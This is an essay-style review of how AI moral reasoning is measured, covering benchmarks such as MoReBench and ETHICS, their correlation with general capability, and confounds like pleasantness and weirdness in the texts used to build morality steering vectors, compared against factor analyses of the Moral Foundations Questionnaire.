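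*MoReBench* (2025) grades a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. It has 1,000 dilemmas. Some are everyday ones, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked. Others involve decisions by an AI agent, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, each with a weight from −3 to +3. For each dilemma, a second expert reviewed the criteria and could change them or add more.

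Of the five benchmarks, this one comes closest to testing moral competence rather than correct answers. It also allows for reasonable disagreement. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. A sample that small could miss a modest bias, but the result suggests the criteria do not simply reward one side.

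A language model decides whether each criterion is met, and most of the reported results come from models' "thinking traces", the reasoning they write before answering (usually summarized for closed models). Longer traces have more chances to meet a criterion, and in several model families the smallest model scored highest. To correct for length, the researchers also report the score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length in characters. A model that scores 0.60 with 3,000 characters drops to 0.20, while one that scores 0.45 with 1,500 characters gets 0.30. Both versions are defensible, but they can rank models in opposite orders, so neither purely measures how well a model reasons.

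The models also met, on average, 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing moral considerations against one another. Scale Labs, an AI company's research arm, concludes that training models to follow safety rules has not given them sound moral reasoning. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but the criteria about harmful advice are also easier to meet. A model can meet them by leaving out dangerous advice, whereas it has to write something specific to show that it has weighed two duties.

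### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Benchmarks outside morality have problems like these too. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts checked those and reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. They recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its questions, scored the answers and defended its conclusions.

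Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, a generous count that includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

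Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of eight recommendations and illustrated it with a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Here is how ETHICS does on the same checklist.

| Recommendation | ETHICS |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Partly. The target is the ability to predict widespread moral judgments, and each of the five parts has its own score, but one part is about pleasantness. |
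| Measure only that | Partly. Many examples come in near-identical pairs with different labels, which makes it harder to guess from single words. Some deontology items test only physical knowledge. |
| Use representative questions | No. Workers made up scenarios freely, and the researchers removed contested ones. |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Mostly. Nearly all the material is new, and the paper explains how the researchers chose the Reddit posts. |
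| Prepare for contamination (models seeing the test during training) | No. The dataset is public, and the paper describes no secret set of questions. |
| Compare models statistically | No. The main results have no error bars, and each is the best of several training runs. |
| Analyze errors | Yes. In one case, changing a woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the predicted probability that an act was wrong from 55% to 46%. |
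| Argue for validity | Partly. The paper appeals to well-known ethical theories but does not compare scores with conduct or with another moral test. |

Some of these faults would be easy to fix. Researchers could add error bars in an afternoon, and *MoReBench* already reserves half of its dilemmas as a private test set. The utilitarianism part would be harder to fix, because new questions of the same kind would have the same fault. A benchmark could satisfy most of the checklist and still measure the wrong thing.

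### Telling moral scores apart from general ability

More capable models tend to do better on almost any test with right answers. If a moral score rises only because models are getting more capable, the rise isn't evidence that they are getting more moral. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) raised this concern about safety benchmarks in general, and found that many of them ranked models in much the same order as a general capability score did.

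Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas of convergent and discriminant validity. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and excluded eight whose rankings were unreliable. They then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups did. The ethics benchmarks failed this test because their rankings agreed more with those of capability benchmarks than with one another.

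They also tried to predict whether a model would get each question right, first using one ability score for both benchmarks in a pair and then using a separate score for each. If the two benchmarks measure different things, separate scores should predict better. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved prediction by only 0.012 for pairs of one ethics and one capability benchmark, the same as for two capability benchmarks. The method can detect a difference where there is one, since the gain was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

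These results count against treating a score on ETHICS as a measure of good character, but the evidence about moral benchmarks is thin. The ethics group contained only ETHICS and MoralChoice, so agreement within the group is measured by a single correlation. That correlation is between accuracy on clear-cut cases and a tendency to choose one side of an ambiguous dilemma, and two good tests of such different things could disagree.

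Answer format may also explain part of the overlap. Across refusal, reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Similarly, in the activity wheel example, hunger and thirst scores agreed because both came from the same apparatus.

ETHICS can correlate with capability and still be valid for its stated purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to measure *knowledge* of moral concepts, and a model that knows more about the world should be better at predicting what people will condemn. Readers go wrong when they treat that knowledge as a sign of good behaviour, since a con artist can use knowledge of what people find trustworthy to deceive them.

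One way to separate moral ability from general ability is to remove the effect of general ability from the scores before comparing them, which Desai and colleagues suggest for future work. Suppose models of a certain general ability average 80% on ETHICS, and one of them gets 84%. The extra four points might reflect something specifically moral, luck, or familiarity with the questions. The moral explanation would become more plausible if models with extra points on ETHICS also had them on a very different moral test.

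*MoReBench* scores correlate only weakly with tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference (−0.245 to 0.216), which suggests that they don't simply measure capability. But the main results cover only 14 models, and with so few, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one from about −0.4 to 0.7. A low correlation with capability also doesn't prove validity, because a score that mostly tracked the length of a model's reasoning could have one too.

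### Whether a crowd's verdict can be right

A benchmark with clean labels and no overlap with capability would still face a more basic objection. Debate over it intensified with Delphi, a system that Jiang and colleagues trained on about 1.7 million crowd judgments and released in 2021. Users could type in almost any act and get a short verdict, such as "it's wrong".

Critics, including Talat and colleagues, argued that a model cannot learn right and wrong this way. The labels record what some people said about a brief description, so on this account a model that matches them perfectly has learned what those people think. Majority opinion does not prove that an act is right or wrong, and majorities in many societies once accepted slavery. Combining the answers also hides who disagreed and why, so a model can present a contested view as settled.

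Delphi's creators replied that it was a research prototype for modeling people's judgments, and that they had never meant it as a moral authority or a source of advice. They also argued that AI systems already deal with moral situations, so failing to teach them human norms is also risky.

The reply defends the research well, but it is less convincing about the way the system presented its answers. "It's wrong" sounds like a moral verdict rather than a survey result such as "most of the people we asked said it was wrong." The same mistake is easy to make with a benchmark called ETHICS, even though its paper describes the task as predicting widespread judgments. The moral scenarios in MMLU are clearer because each question specifies whose standards it is about and in what year.

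Even if the critics are right, a score can measure how well a model predicts a particular group's reactions. That is useful if an assistant has to notice that a draft email will offend its reader, or explain why a plan is likely to cause outrage. A very low score can also be a useful warning, once the tester has ruled out a problem with the format. A model that labels burglary acceptable is probably not ready to give advice, whichever moral theory is correct.

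A score that measures agreement with a group's moral judgments should come with a description of that group. The ETHICS labels reflect the judgments of English-speaking crowd workers and Reddit voters on questions where they mostly agreed. When Hendrycks and colleagues had workers in India relabel the short commonsense examples, the majority label matched the original 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than different values.

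A benchmark could also keep the disagreement instead of discarding it, and test whether a model can predict when people will be divided. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this with about 1,000 contentious stories. The three models they tested scored between 56% and 69% at distinguishing these from clear-cut stories, where chance is 50%. Those models are long out of date, but the test is still a good idea because someone asking for advice may need to know that reasonable people disagree as much as they need to know the majority view.

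## Checking what the contrasting texts vary

Readers can inspect and dispute a moral benchmark's answer key, but for a morality direction they have only the two sets of texts used to compute it. Any consistent difference between those sets becomes part of the vector.

Suppose the texts in each pair differ by 1 unit in moral content and by 2 units in pleasantness, and the model represents the two along perpendicular directions. The steering vector is then (1, 2), with length √(1² + 2²) = √5. Its cosine similarity with the purely moral direction is 1/√5, or about 0.45, which is an angle of 63 degrees. If the researcher rewrites the texts so that the difference in pleasantness shrinks to 0.2, the cosine rises to 1/√1.04, or about 0.98, and the angle falls to 11 degrees. Steering harder with the original vector would not reduce the angle, because each extra unit of moral content would still add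 two units of pleasantness.

Small confounds (unwanted differences that accompany the intended one) also add up. A single confound of half a unit leaves the cosine at 0.89, which most researchers would accept, but seven independent confounds of that size lower it to 0.60. Nobody can measure these units in a real model, so researchers have to do most of their checking on the texts.

### The first morality directions

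Schramowski and colleagues introduced one of the earliest morality directions in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2022). They put verbs into question templates such as "Should I …?" and used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these lists varied most. Yu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models organize moral judgments in ways that fit people's perceptions of right and wrong.

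The templates were a good idea because they keep grammar and length nearly constant, but everything about the verb still varies. "Murder" differs from "smile" in how wrong it is, but also in how pleasant and serious it is and what sort of text it usually appears in. A bare verb also leaves out the object, so "kill" doesn't distinguish killing weeds from killing a neighbor.

Principal component analysis can make this problem worse because it doesn't use labels showing which variation is moral. If moral content and pleasantness varied independently across the verbs, and pleasantness varied more widely, the first component would point entirely along pleasantness. In practice the two usually go together, so the component would mix them. Verbs that break this pattern, such as "amputate" (unpleasant but sometimes right) and "flatter" (pleasant but sometimes wrong), help distinguish the two.

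Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used moral and immoral texts to estimate a direction in the internal activations of models that generate text. They used such directions to control models as well as to read them. Whole texts can show who is doing what to whom, which single verbs cannot, but they also leave more room for accidental differences. Descriptions of immoral acts tend to contain victims, conflict and danger, so a direction built from them may respond to an exciting story in which nobody does anything wrong.

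### How the vignettes were written and screened

The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Yu and colleagues expanded to build their vectors, are more carefully controlled than most contrasting texts. The psychologists who wrote them wanted them to be suitable for brain-imaging studies, where a difference in sentence length or grammar can itself change neural activity. They therefore began every vignette with "You see", kept each one to 14 to 17 words, and set limits on reading difficulty.

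They had further rules for keeping the foundations apart. The care vignettes involve strangers, because hurting a friend might also count as disloyal. They leave out bosses and teachers, because harm by a superior tended to suggest oppression and harm to a superior disrespect. The loyalty vignettes take place in public, where the act can damage the group's reputation. In one, an ambassador jokes abroad about how stupid the people back home are.

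The full set has 132 vignettes, including the odd but harmless acts. The psychologists tested them on 616 people in three waves, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and rewrote or dropped the weak vignettes after each wave. Each person read about 15 vignettes, rated how wrong each act was, and chose the main reason from a list with one option per foundation and one for acts that were not wrong. The psychologists kept a vignette if at least 60% of its raters chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any other single foundation. They also avoided using words from the list of reasons, such as "betrayal", in the vignettes so that people could not simply match words, though one "cheating" remained. After a second study of which vignettes people judge alike, they recommended a set of 90.

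The 60% rule is fairly loose, since only about 30 people rated each vignette. If half the population would assign a vignette to care, it still has an 18% chance of passing. The care vignettes also had the lowest average agreement, at 69%.

The screening dealt with the differences that matter to brain imaging but left others that are a bigger problem for steering. On a scale from 0 to 4, people's emotional response averaged between 1.6 and 2.3 for the different foundations but only 0.5 for the odd acts, so a vector that contrasts the two will include emotional intensity. The psychologists did not ask how pleasant the vignettes were. They also put physical disgust into every sanctity vignette to avoid a dispute about whether moral disgust is the same emotion. That is reasonable in a study of people, but a sanctity vector built from these texts cannot separate sanctity from disgust.

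### Whether purity violations are just weird

*Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* reports that in one of the sanctity vignettes, a morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body. In one of the care vignettes, a zoo trainer jabs a dolphin to make it perform. Both acts are unpleasant to imagine, but the first is much stranger.

Gray and Keeney (2015), in *Impure, or Just Weird?*, argued that differences like this, which they called scenario sampling bias, undermine much of the evidence for purity as a separate foundation. The purity scenarios differed from the harm scenarios in severity and in weirdness, meaning how bizarre or unusual an act is, and either could explain why people judge the two sets differently. Schein and Gray later compared building a theory of moral judgment on incest and dead chickens to building a theory of mammals on the platypus. According to Boots (2025),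 in *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity*, the same line of research suggested that "impure" works as a synonym for "morally wrong", which would weaken any screening that relies on people sorting acts into "purity" and other categories.

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto, who defend moral foundations theory, replied to Gray's wider research program on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They objected that Gray and his colleagues had tested a caricature of the theory, in which each foundation is a mental module that detects only one kind of wrong. They wrote that the actual theory claims only that people are prepared in advance to moralize several classes of concern, which is compatible with someone seeing both harm and degradation in an impure act. They also accused their opponents of claiming that all morality reduces to harm while testing only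 the weaker claim that harm is the most important concern. They conceded that judgments of harm are more common than other moral judgments, at least in Western cultures.

These points about the theory are fair, but they don't settle whether the purity scenarios were too weird to support it. (Graham commented on the weirdness paper separately, and Gray answered him.) Experiments that vary the acts are more helpful. Rottman and Young (2019) varied the frequency or extent of violations. Judgments of harm depended heavily on the amount, while judgments of purity barely did, as though a trace of impurity were enough. Defenders of the harm-based theory suggested that weirdness might explain this result too.

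Boots tested that suggestion by making harmful acts weird. In the new scenarios, for example, a man throws a microwave at a cow, and somebody frees a hungry bear from a bicycle-riding circus act inside an elementary school. In a preregistered experiment, 314 American adults rated the wrongness of harmful, weird-and-harmful and impure acts from 1 to 100. Each act came in a small or a large version, such as punching one person or 20, or touching one corpse or 20. The effect size in the last column is the statistically adjusted difference between the two versions, in standard deviations.

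| Kind of act | Small version | Large version | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 68.5 | 80.2 | 0.39 |
| Weird harm | 72.7 | 81.9 | 0.27 |
| Purity | 73.4 | 75.3 | 0.02 |

If weirdness made people insensitive to amount, the results for weird harms should have resembled those for purity violations, but they mostly did not. The adjusted increase was 11.1 points for ordinary harm, 7.9 for weird harm and 0.7 for purity, so making harms weird closed nearly a third of the gap between harm and purity. A ceiling on the scale can't explain the difference between weird harm and purity, because ratings for small weird harms started almost as high as those for small purity violations and still rose.

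A harm theorist could still reply that punching 19 more people obviously does more harm, but touching 19 more corpses may not seem to, and participants in the main experiment rated only wrongness. Also, the microwave is a weird prop, whereas touching a corpse is a weird act in itself. The experiment counts against weirdness as the whole explanation for purity. It also supports Gray and Keeney's more general warning, because a feature nobody meant to study changed the size of the result.

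The choice of texts can reverse a finding. Earlier research had suggested that people regard moral claims as objective, more like facts than preferences. Theriault, Young and others (2018) asked participants to rate how far each claim was "about facts", "about preferences" and "about morality", and moral claims looked largely like preferences. This held both for 24 claims the researchers wrote and for 22 they adapted from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Theriault and Young caution that such studies support conclusions about the texts they used, but not necessarily about morality as a whole. Texts can also differ in severity, which Gray and Keeney worried was a confound in earlier scenarios. In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, sanctity violations are rated the most wrong and loyalty violations the least.

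For steering, comparing every foundation with the same set of weird but harmless acts doesn't control for weirdness. A shared control set can remove what all the foundations have in common, but not a confound that affects some of them more than others. Suppose that, on some scale of weirdness, the sanctity texts average 4, the care texts 1 and the harmless acts 3. The sanctity vector then includes +1 of weirdness and the care vector −2, so adding the care vector makes the output more ordinary. The two vectors still differ by 3, as the original texts did, because the same amount was subtracted from both.

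### Catching unwanted differences

The pilot study that Boots ran before the experiment is a good model for checking contrastive texts. In the pilot, 176 people rated 40 candidate acts for harm, impurity and weirdness, and Boots kept 30 of the acts. The weird harms in the final set were about as harmful as the ordinary harms and about as weird as the purity violations. Researchers who build steering vectors could do the same, though they have more differences to check.

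Pleasantness, which contaminated the toy care vector earlier, is the most likely confound. For example, the measured sentiment of Yu and colleagues' texts is +0.21 for loyalty and −0.19 for authority. The remedy is to collect ratings of pleasantness separately from ratings of wrongness. *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018) does this for 2,941 photographs. It contains more than 820,000 judgments, about 279 per picture, covering pleasantness, emotional arousal, wrongness and relevance to each of the five foundations. With similar ratings of texts, a researcher can find control texts that are as unpleasant as the cruel ones, such as accounts of floods or painful illnesses. A care vector built without these control texts fails the check if it gives them high scores.

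A researcher can also build a pleasantness direction from texts with no moral content and subtract the part of the care vector that lies along it. In the example at the start of this section, this turns (1, 2) into (1, 0). With a real model, the subtraction may also remove part of what makes something a matter of care, because suffering is unpleasant by nature. Matching the texts is safer because the researcher can see what was removed.

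Severity is harder to classify, since being worse is part of being wrong. It becomes a confound when a researcher compares foundations. If the care texts describe assaults and the loyalty texts describe tactless jokes, the "care minus loyalty" vector partly represents "serious minus trivial". The researcher can fix this by choosing texts with similar wrongness ratings from each foundation. To check for the problem, the researcher can project new violations onto this vector. A grave betrayal should not score higher than a minor act of unkindness just because it is worse.

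Ratings can also help control for oddness. In *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018) had 322 Americans and 253 Australians rate short videos of immoral behavior, including for how weird or uncommon the acts were. A researcher with such ratings can match the two sets on oddness, or add harmless but odd acts, such as ironing lettuce, to the control set until the averages agree. A sanctity vector fails the check if it responds strongly to these harmless acts.

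A vector can separate two sets of texts by vocabulary alone. If the violations contain "cruel" and "hurt" and the control texts don't, the researcher learns little from a perfect separation. One quick test is to train a classifier that only counts words. If it can sort the texts, so could a vector that tracks vocabulary. A more direct test is to paraphrase violations without the tell-tale words and to use those words in harmless sentences. "He was cruel to his father" and "He left his father's calls unanswered for a year" should both score high on care, while "This shampoo is cruelty-free" should not. A vector that scores the shampoo sentence above the one about unanswered calls has probably picked up the word "cruel".

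Contrasting texts can differ in topic even when no single word separates them. Many of the authority vignettes involve bosses, so a vector built from them could respond to workplaces in general. The best protection is a control text about the same situation, so that an employee who undermines her boss in a meeting is paired with one who takes notes. Reblitz-Richardson paired each moral sentence with a neutral one on a similar topic, and also built a matched set of non-moral concepts to compare with the moral ones. If ordinary minutes of a staff meeting score high on authority, the vector is partly measuring topic.

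The usual safeguard against length differences limits them within each pair but not on average. Reblitz-Richardson accepted a pair only if the longer sentence was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter one, which allows a moral sentence of 15 words next to a neutral one of 10. If the moral sentence were longer in every pair, all the pairs could pass while the average difference stayed large. Researchers should therefore check the average as well as each pair. They can also test the effect of length directly by padding some neutral sentences with irrelevant words and seeing whether their scores change.

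The effect of a difference between the texts also depends on how researchers record activations. Yu and colleagues use only the last token of each text, so if one set of texts ended in a full stop and the other did not, the sets would differ at the very token being measured. Reblitz-Richardson averages over all the tokens, which dilutes the effect of any one of them.

Style has become a concern because language models now write many of the texts. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 1,200 candidate pairs from handwritten examples, automatically filtered out duplicates, pairs with giveaway keywords and pairs that differed too much in length or meaning, and used 240. Having the same model write both sides of each pair is sensible because much of its style should cancel out, whereas comparing human-written violations with machine-written control texts would be the worst arrangement.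 But a model may write more dramatically when asked to depict immorality, and that difference would remain.

The most useful check on style is to test the vector on text that ordinary people wrote for their own reasons. Yu and colleagues did this with Reddit posts that human annotators had labeled by foundation. They ran each post through the model without its label, projected its activations onto each vector, and measured the gap between the scores of posts with and without a given label. A vector that separated the vignettes but not the posts would probably reflect the vignettes' format.

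A vector that passes this test captures more than the words "You see" or a chatbot's turns of phrase. It could still be tracking pleasantness, because Reddit posts about cruelty are unpleasant as well. Natural text reproduces whatever associations exist in the world, so ruling out confounds of that kind requires examples that break the association, such as a cheerful account of a swindle or a grim account of a necessary operation.

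### When a text describes a concern and when it endorses it

Even perfectly matched texts can leave the meaning of a vector unclear. A report of a man kicking a dog is relevant to care without expressing it. A vector built from such reports might represent the topic of suffering, cruelty, or disapproval of cruelty. The Moral Foundations Vignettes can't separate these possibilities because they describe violations and leave out good deeds and the narrator's opinion.

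In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built their care vector differently, using pairs of texts that share an opening but have contrasting endings, one virtuous and one vicious. In one pair, set at an animal shelter, the narrator either volunteers to help the animals or ignores their needs. Subtracting the vicious endings from the virtuous ones gives a direction from indifference to compassion.

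Two vectors that are both called "care vectors" could point in largely opposite directions if they are built from different contrasts. Suppose each text is described by two numbers. The first is 1 if care is at issue and 0 if not. The second is +1 if the act is kind, −1 if it is cruel and 0 if it is neither. Kind texts are then at (1, 1), cruel texts at (1, −1) and texts about sun hats at (0, 0). Violations minus sun hats, one of the contrasts that Yu and colleagues used, gives (1, −1). Virtue minus vice, which Hu and colleagues used, gives (0, 2). The cosine between these two vectors is −0.71.

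Yu and colleagues' steering result is some evidence that their vector didn't mainly push models towards cruelty, since that should have lowered the care score, which instead rose. But a model might agree more strongly with statements about compassion either because it disapproves of cruelty more or only because it has become more likely to produce text about suffering. An assistant with the first change would object when somebody proposed to cause pain, while one with the second might bring up pain in every conversation.

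Adding good deeds to the texts helps. If half of the care texts describe kindness and half describe cruelty, their average in the calculation above is (1, 0), which isolates the topic of care. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* used 150 everyday scenarios that could supply such texts, including compassionate acts such as lending money to a struggling musician. Participants rated each scenario on 13 scales, with separate ones for harm, emotional aversion and moral appropriateness.

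To isolate endorsement, a researcher also has to vary the speaker's opinion. The following four texts do this.

| Text | Act | Opinion | Endorses care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He comforted the injured dog, and I admire him for it. | Kind | Approval | Yes |
| He kicked the injured dog, and I despise him for it. | Cruel | Disapproval | Yes |
| He kicked the injured dog, and I admire him for it. | Cruel | Approval | No |
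| He comforted the injured dog, and I despise him for it. | Kind | Disapproval | No |

If the first two texts form set A and the last two form set B, each set has one kind act, one cruel act, one approval and one disapproval. The two sets also contain exactly the same words. They therefore match in topic, vocabulary, length and the pleasantness of the acts, and differ only in whether the opinions fit a concern for care.

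This design also has a confound. People rarely despise somebody for comforting a dog, so the texts in set B are odder than those in set A, and the vector will partly represent how ordinary the texts are. A researcher could measure this with texts that express equally strange opinions about morally neutral acts, such as "He put the lid back on the jar, and I despise him for it." If the vector separates these texts from normal opinions about the same acts as well as it separates set A from set B, it is probably detecting surprise.

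## Testing whether the parts fit together as the theory predicts

A theory that divides morality into parts also predicts how those parts relate. If Moral Foundations Theory is right, people who rate one care item highly should tend to rate the other five highly too, and their care scores should correlate more strongly with their fairness scores than with their purity scores. Psychologists have tested such predictions using people's answers to the MFQ for more than a decade. Researchers now run similar tests on directions inside language models, but the two kinds of evidence differ more than they appear to.

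### Two ways to check a questionnaire

The simpler check is internal consistency, which psychologists usually report as Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has k items and the average correlation between them is r, its standardized alpha is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Six items with an average correlation of 0.2 have an alpha of 0.60, and six with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.86. Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum for a usable scale.

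The MFQ's subscales often fall short of that. Francis (2023) lists several studies that found low alphas for the five foundations. In the Polish sample of *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, alpha was 0.61 for care and 0.56 for fairness. But *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations* reports values from 0.78 for care to 0.91 for sanctity on a questionnaire of the same design. Alpha depends on the respondents as well as the items, because answers correlate more strongly when respondents' moral views vary widely.

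A low alpha means noisy scores, but a high one doesn't show that a scale measures a single thing. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* pooled loyalty, authority and purity into one binding score with an alpha of 0.92. If 18 items form three separate clusters of six, with correlations of 0.5 within each cluster and 0.1 between clusters, their alpha is still 0.83, because alpha tends to rise with the number of items.

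Factor analysis can detect such clusters. It models the 435 correlations among the MFQ's 30 items as the result of a few unobserved causes, called factors. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. If two care items each load 0.6 on a care factor, they should correlate 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). If the fairness items also load 0.6 on their own factor, and the two factors correlate 0.5, then a care item and a fairness item should correlate only 0.18 (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6). If care and fairness were one factor, that correlation would also be 0.36, so researchers can test which account fits the data better.

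In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which factor and then measures how well the model reproduces the data. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a Dutch study, lists the models usually compared: a single morality factor, two factors (individualizing and binding), three factors based on Richard Shweder's ethics of autonomy, community and divinity, and the five factors of moral foundations theory.

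Two measures of fit come up repeatedly. The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of a baseline model's misfit that the tested model removes, where the baseline assumes that no items correlate. A perfect model scores 1, and the usual standard is at least 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the misfit that remains, adjusted for the model's complexity, and should be below about 0.06.

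### What people's answers show

The original MFQ has never fitted its intended structure well. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reviews earlier tests of that structure. Graham and colleagues, who designed the questionnaire, tested it on 34,476 people online. A model with five correlated factors fitted better than every simpler model and had a good RMSEA of 0.046, but its CFI was only 0.824. The CFI was 0.829 in a national sample in New Zealand and about 0.68 in samples of Swedish and South Korean students.

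Some studies found fewer than five factors. Smith, Hatemi and their colleagues found two, and the structure differed between the United States and Australia. In Britain, Harper and Rhodes found that three factors worked best. The 2021 review listed their result as a five-factor model with a CFI of 0.77, but Zakharin and Bates's *Correction* (2024) lists it as a three-factor model with a CFI of 0.87.

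Part of the problem is that the MFQ mixes two formats, ratings of relevance and ratings of agreement. A person who tends to give high relevance ratings will do so on all 15 relevance items, whichever foundation they measure. Zakharin and Bates compared models with and without factors for these formats. The table gives the CFI for two of their samples and the number of quantities each model estimates from the data.

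| Model | Quantities estimated | UK adults (2,039) | Mostly Western website visitors (7,130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 91 | 0.699 | 0.750 |
| Five factors | 100 | 0.724 | 0.813 |
| Five factors plus two formats | 130 | 0.839 | 0.877 |
| Zakharin and Bates's final model | 232 | 0.964 | 0.971 |

In the British sample, dividing two factors into five raised the CFI by 0.025, while adding the two formats raised it by 0.115. In the larger sample, the two gains were about equal. So the way the MFQ phrases a question can affect the pattern of answers at least as much as the difference between, say, loyalty and purity does.

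Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, found the same problem in five samples totaling 464,229 people. They recommend a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on both a foundation and a format. It fitted much better and changed how strongly the foundations correlated with people's attitudes and moral decisions. They leave open whether the format factors reflect anything psychologically interesting. Anyone who uses the original MFQ to test a steering vector should therefore report the two halves separately. A care vector that raises only the relevance ratings may have changed how the model uses that scale.

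Zakharin and Bates's final model has seven foundations instead of five. Purity splits into one foundation covering disgust and unnaturalness and another covering God, chastity and traditional gender roles. Loyalty splits into loyalty to country and loyalty to family and community. The model also has factors for the two formats, for the individualizing and binding groups, for a political tilt and for a general tendency to give high ratings. This last factor could be moral concern or a habit of agreeing. The MFQ cannot separate the two, since agreeing with any item is scored as more concern.

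This is the first model of the full questionnaire to reach the conventional CFI standard, and Zakharin and Bates tested it on people whose answers had not been used to develop it. But the model makes each answer depend on five factors and estimates 232 quantities to account for 495 means, variances and covariances. The Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit that penalizes this kind of complexity, reached the researchers' own threshold of 0.95 in only one of the five samples, and the fit was weakest in the Chinese sample.

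The care and fairness items did not need to be split in this way. This is some evidence against the cooperation theory in *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019), which predicts that neither care nor purity is a coherent domain, because neither corresponds to a particular type of cooperation. The theory appears to be right about purity and wrong about care. Curry et al. also rejected the five-factor model of the MFQ, and their own questionnaire, with scales for family, bravery and property among others, supported seven factors. Both results are consistent with a pluralist view of morality, but they make it hard to treat the original five foundations as the definitive list.

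### Why angles are not correlations

A factor analysis of the MFQ examines how answers vary together across people. The cosine similarity between a care direction and a loyalty direction is measured within a single model, which is more like studying one person's concepts. How clearly a person distinguishes two concepts doesn't show whether the two quantities are correlated across people. For example, anyone can tell height from weight, but taller people still tend to be heavier.

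The angle between two directions and the correlation between their scores can differ even within one model. Suppose a toy model has a care direction of (1, 0) and a loyalty direction of (0, 1), which are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Three texts have activations of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Their care scores are 1, 2 and 3, and their loyalty scores are the same, so the correlation is 1. In general, the cosine equals the correlation only if activations vary equally and independently in every direction, which we have no reason to expect in a real model.

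The gap matters especially for moral concepts. *Representations of moral violations* argues that people may largely agree about the features of a moral violation, for instance that no authority can make it acceptable, but differ predictably in which acts they consider violations. Factor analysis of a questionnaire detects these differences between people, while a direction inside a model is closer to the shared concept.

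In *The Meanings of Morality*, Hoover, Horton and Dehghani ran factor analysis on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a neural network learns from how words appear together. The resulting factors partly matched Moral Foundations Theory. A word vector doesn't judge anything, so this structure must come from patterns in language. Separable directions could come from the same patterns, which is another reason they can't settle the dispute between pluralists and harm theorists.

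Human factor analysis doesn't settle the dispute either, because a single harm mechanism could produce several factors. Suppose everyone condemns an act only to the extent that they see harm in it, but some people see harm to the nation in a burned flag and others see none. Answers to the loyalty items would then vary together, separately from answers about kicking dogs.

Testing the mechanism directly would be more informative. A researcher could reduce the harm that people perceive in a betrayal, keep everything else the same, and see how much they still condemn it. In a model, the researcher could remove a direction for perceived harm and compare verdicts across topics. If Schein and Gray are right, condemnation of degrading acts should fall sharply along with condemnation of cruel ones. Pluralists would expect much of the condemnation of degrading acts to remain.

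### Six directions in one family of models

Angles can still show how a model organizes moral topics, which is what Reblitz-Richardson wanted to measure. For each of the six foundations, a linear probe learned to separate 32 moral sentences from their 32 neutral partners, with eight more pairs held back for testing. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small base model from the research institute Ai2. Each probe assigns a weight to each of the model's 2,048 activations, and these weights serve as the foundation's direction.

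Each probe's exact direction is uncertain because it has more than 2,000 weights estimated from only 64 sentences. To check how much the directions varied, Reblitz-Richardson randomly redrew the sentence pairs 200 times and retrained each probe. From layer 6 of 16 onward, the new directions had an average cosine of about 0.8 or more with the originals, compared with 0.23 to 0.27 between the directions for different foundations.

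The six non-moral directions, built in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammatical correctness, tense, number and topic, had an average cosine of only 0.013. This shows that the method doesn't make just any six directions overlap. It doesn't show that morality is special, because these six concepts have no common theme. Directions for six sports would probably overlap too, because all the texts would be about sport.

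The comparison also doesn't rule out that the moral overlap is just emotional intensity. Only one of the six comparison concepts, sentiment, was emotional, so the comparison can't show how much emotional concepts overlap with one another. The paper suggests adding a matched set of emotional but non-moral texts as a control. If directions for grief after a natural death, fear of heights and joy at a reunion also had cosines of about 0.25 with one another, emotional intensity alone could explain the moral overlap.

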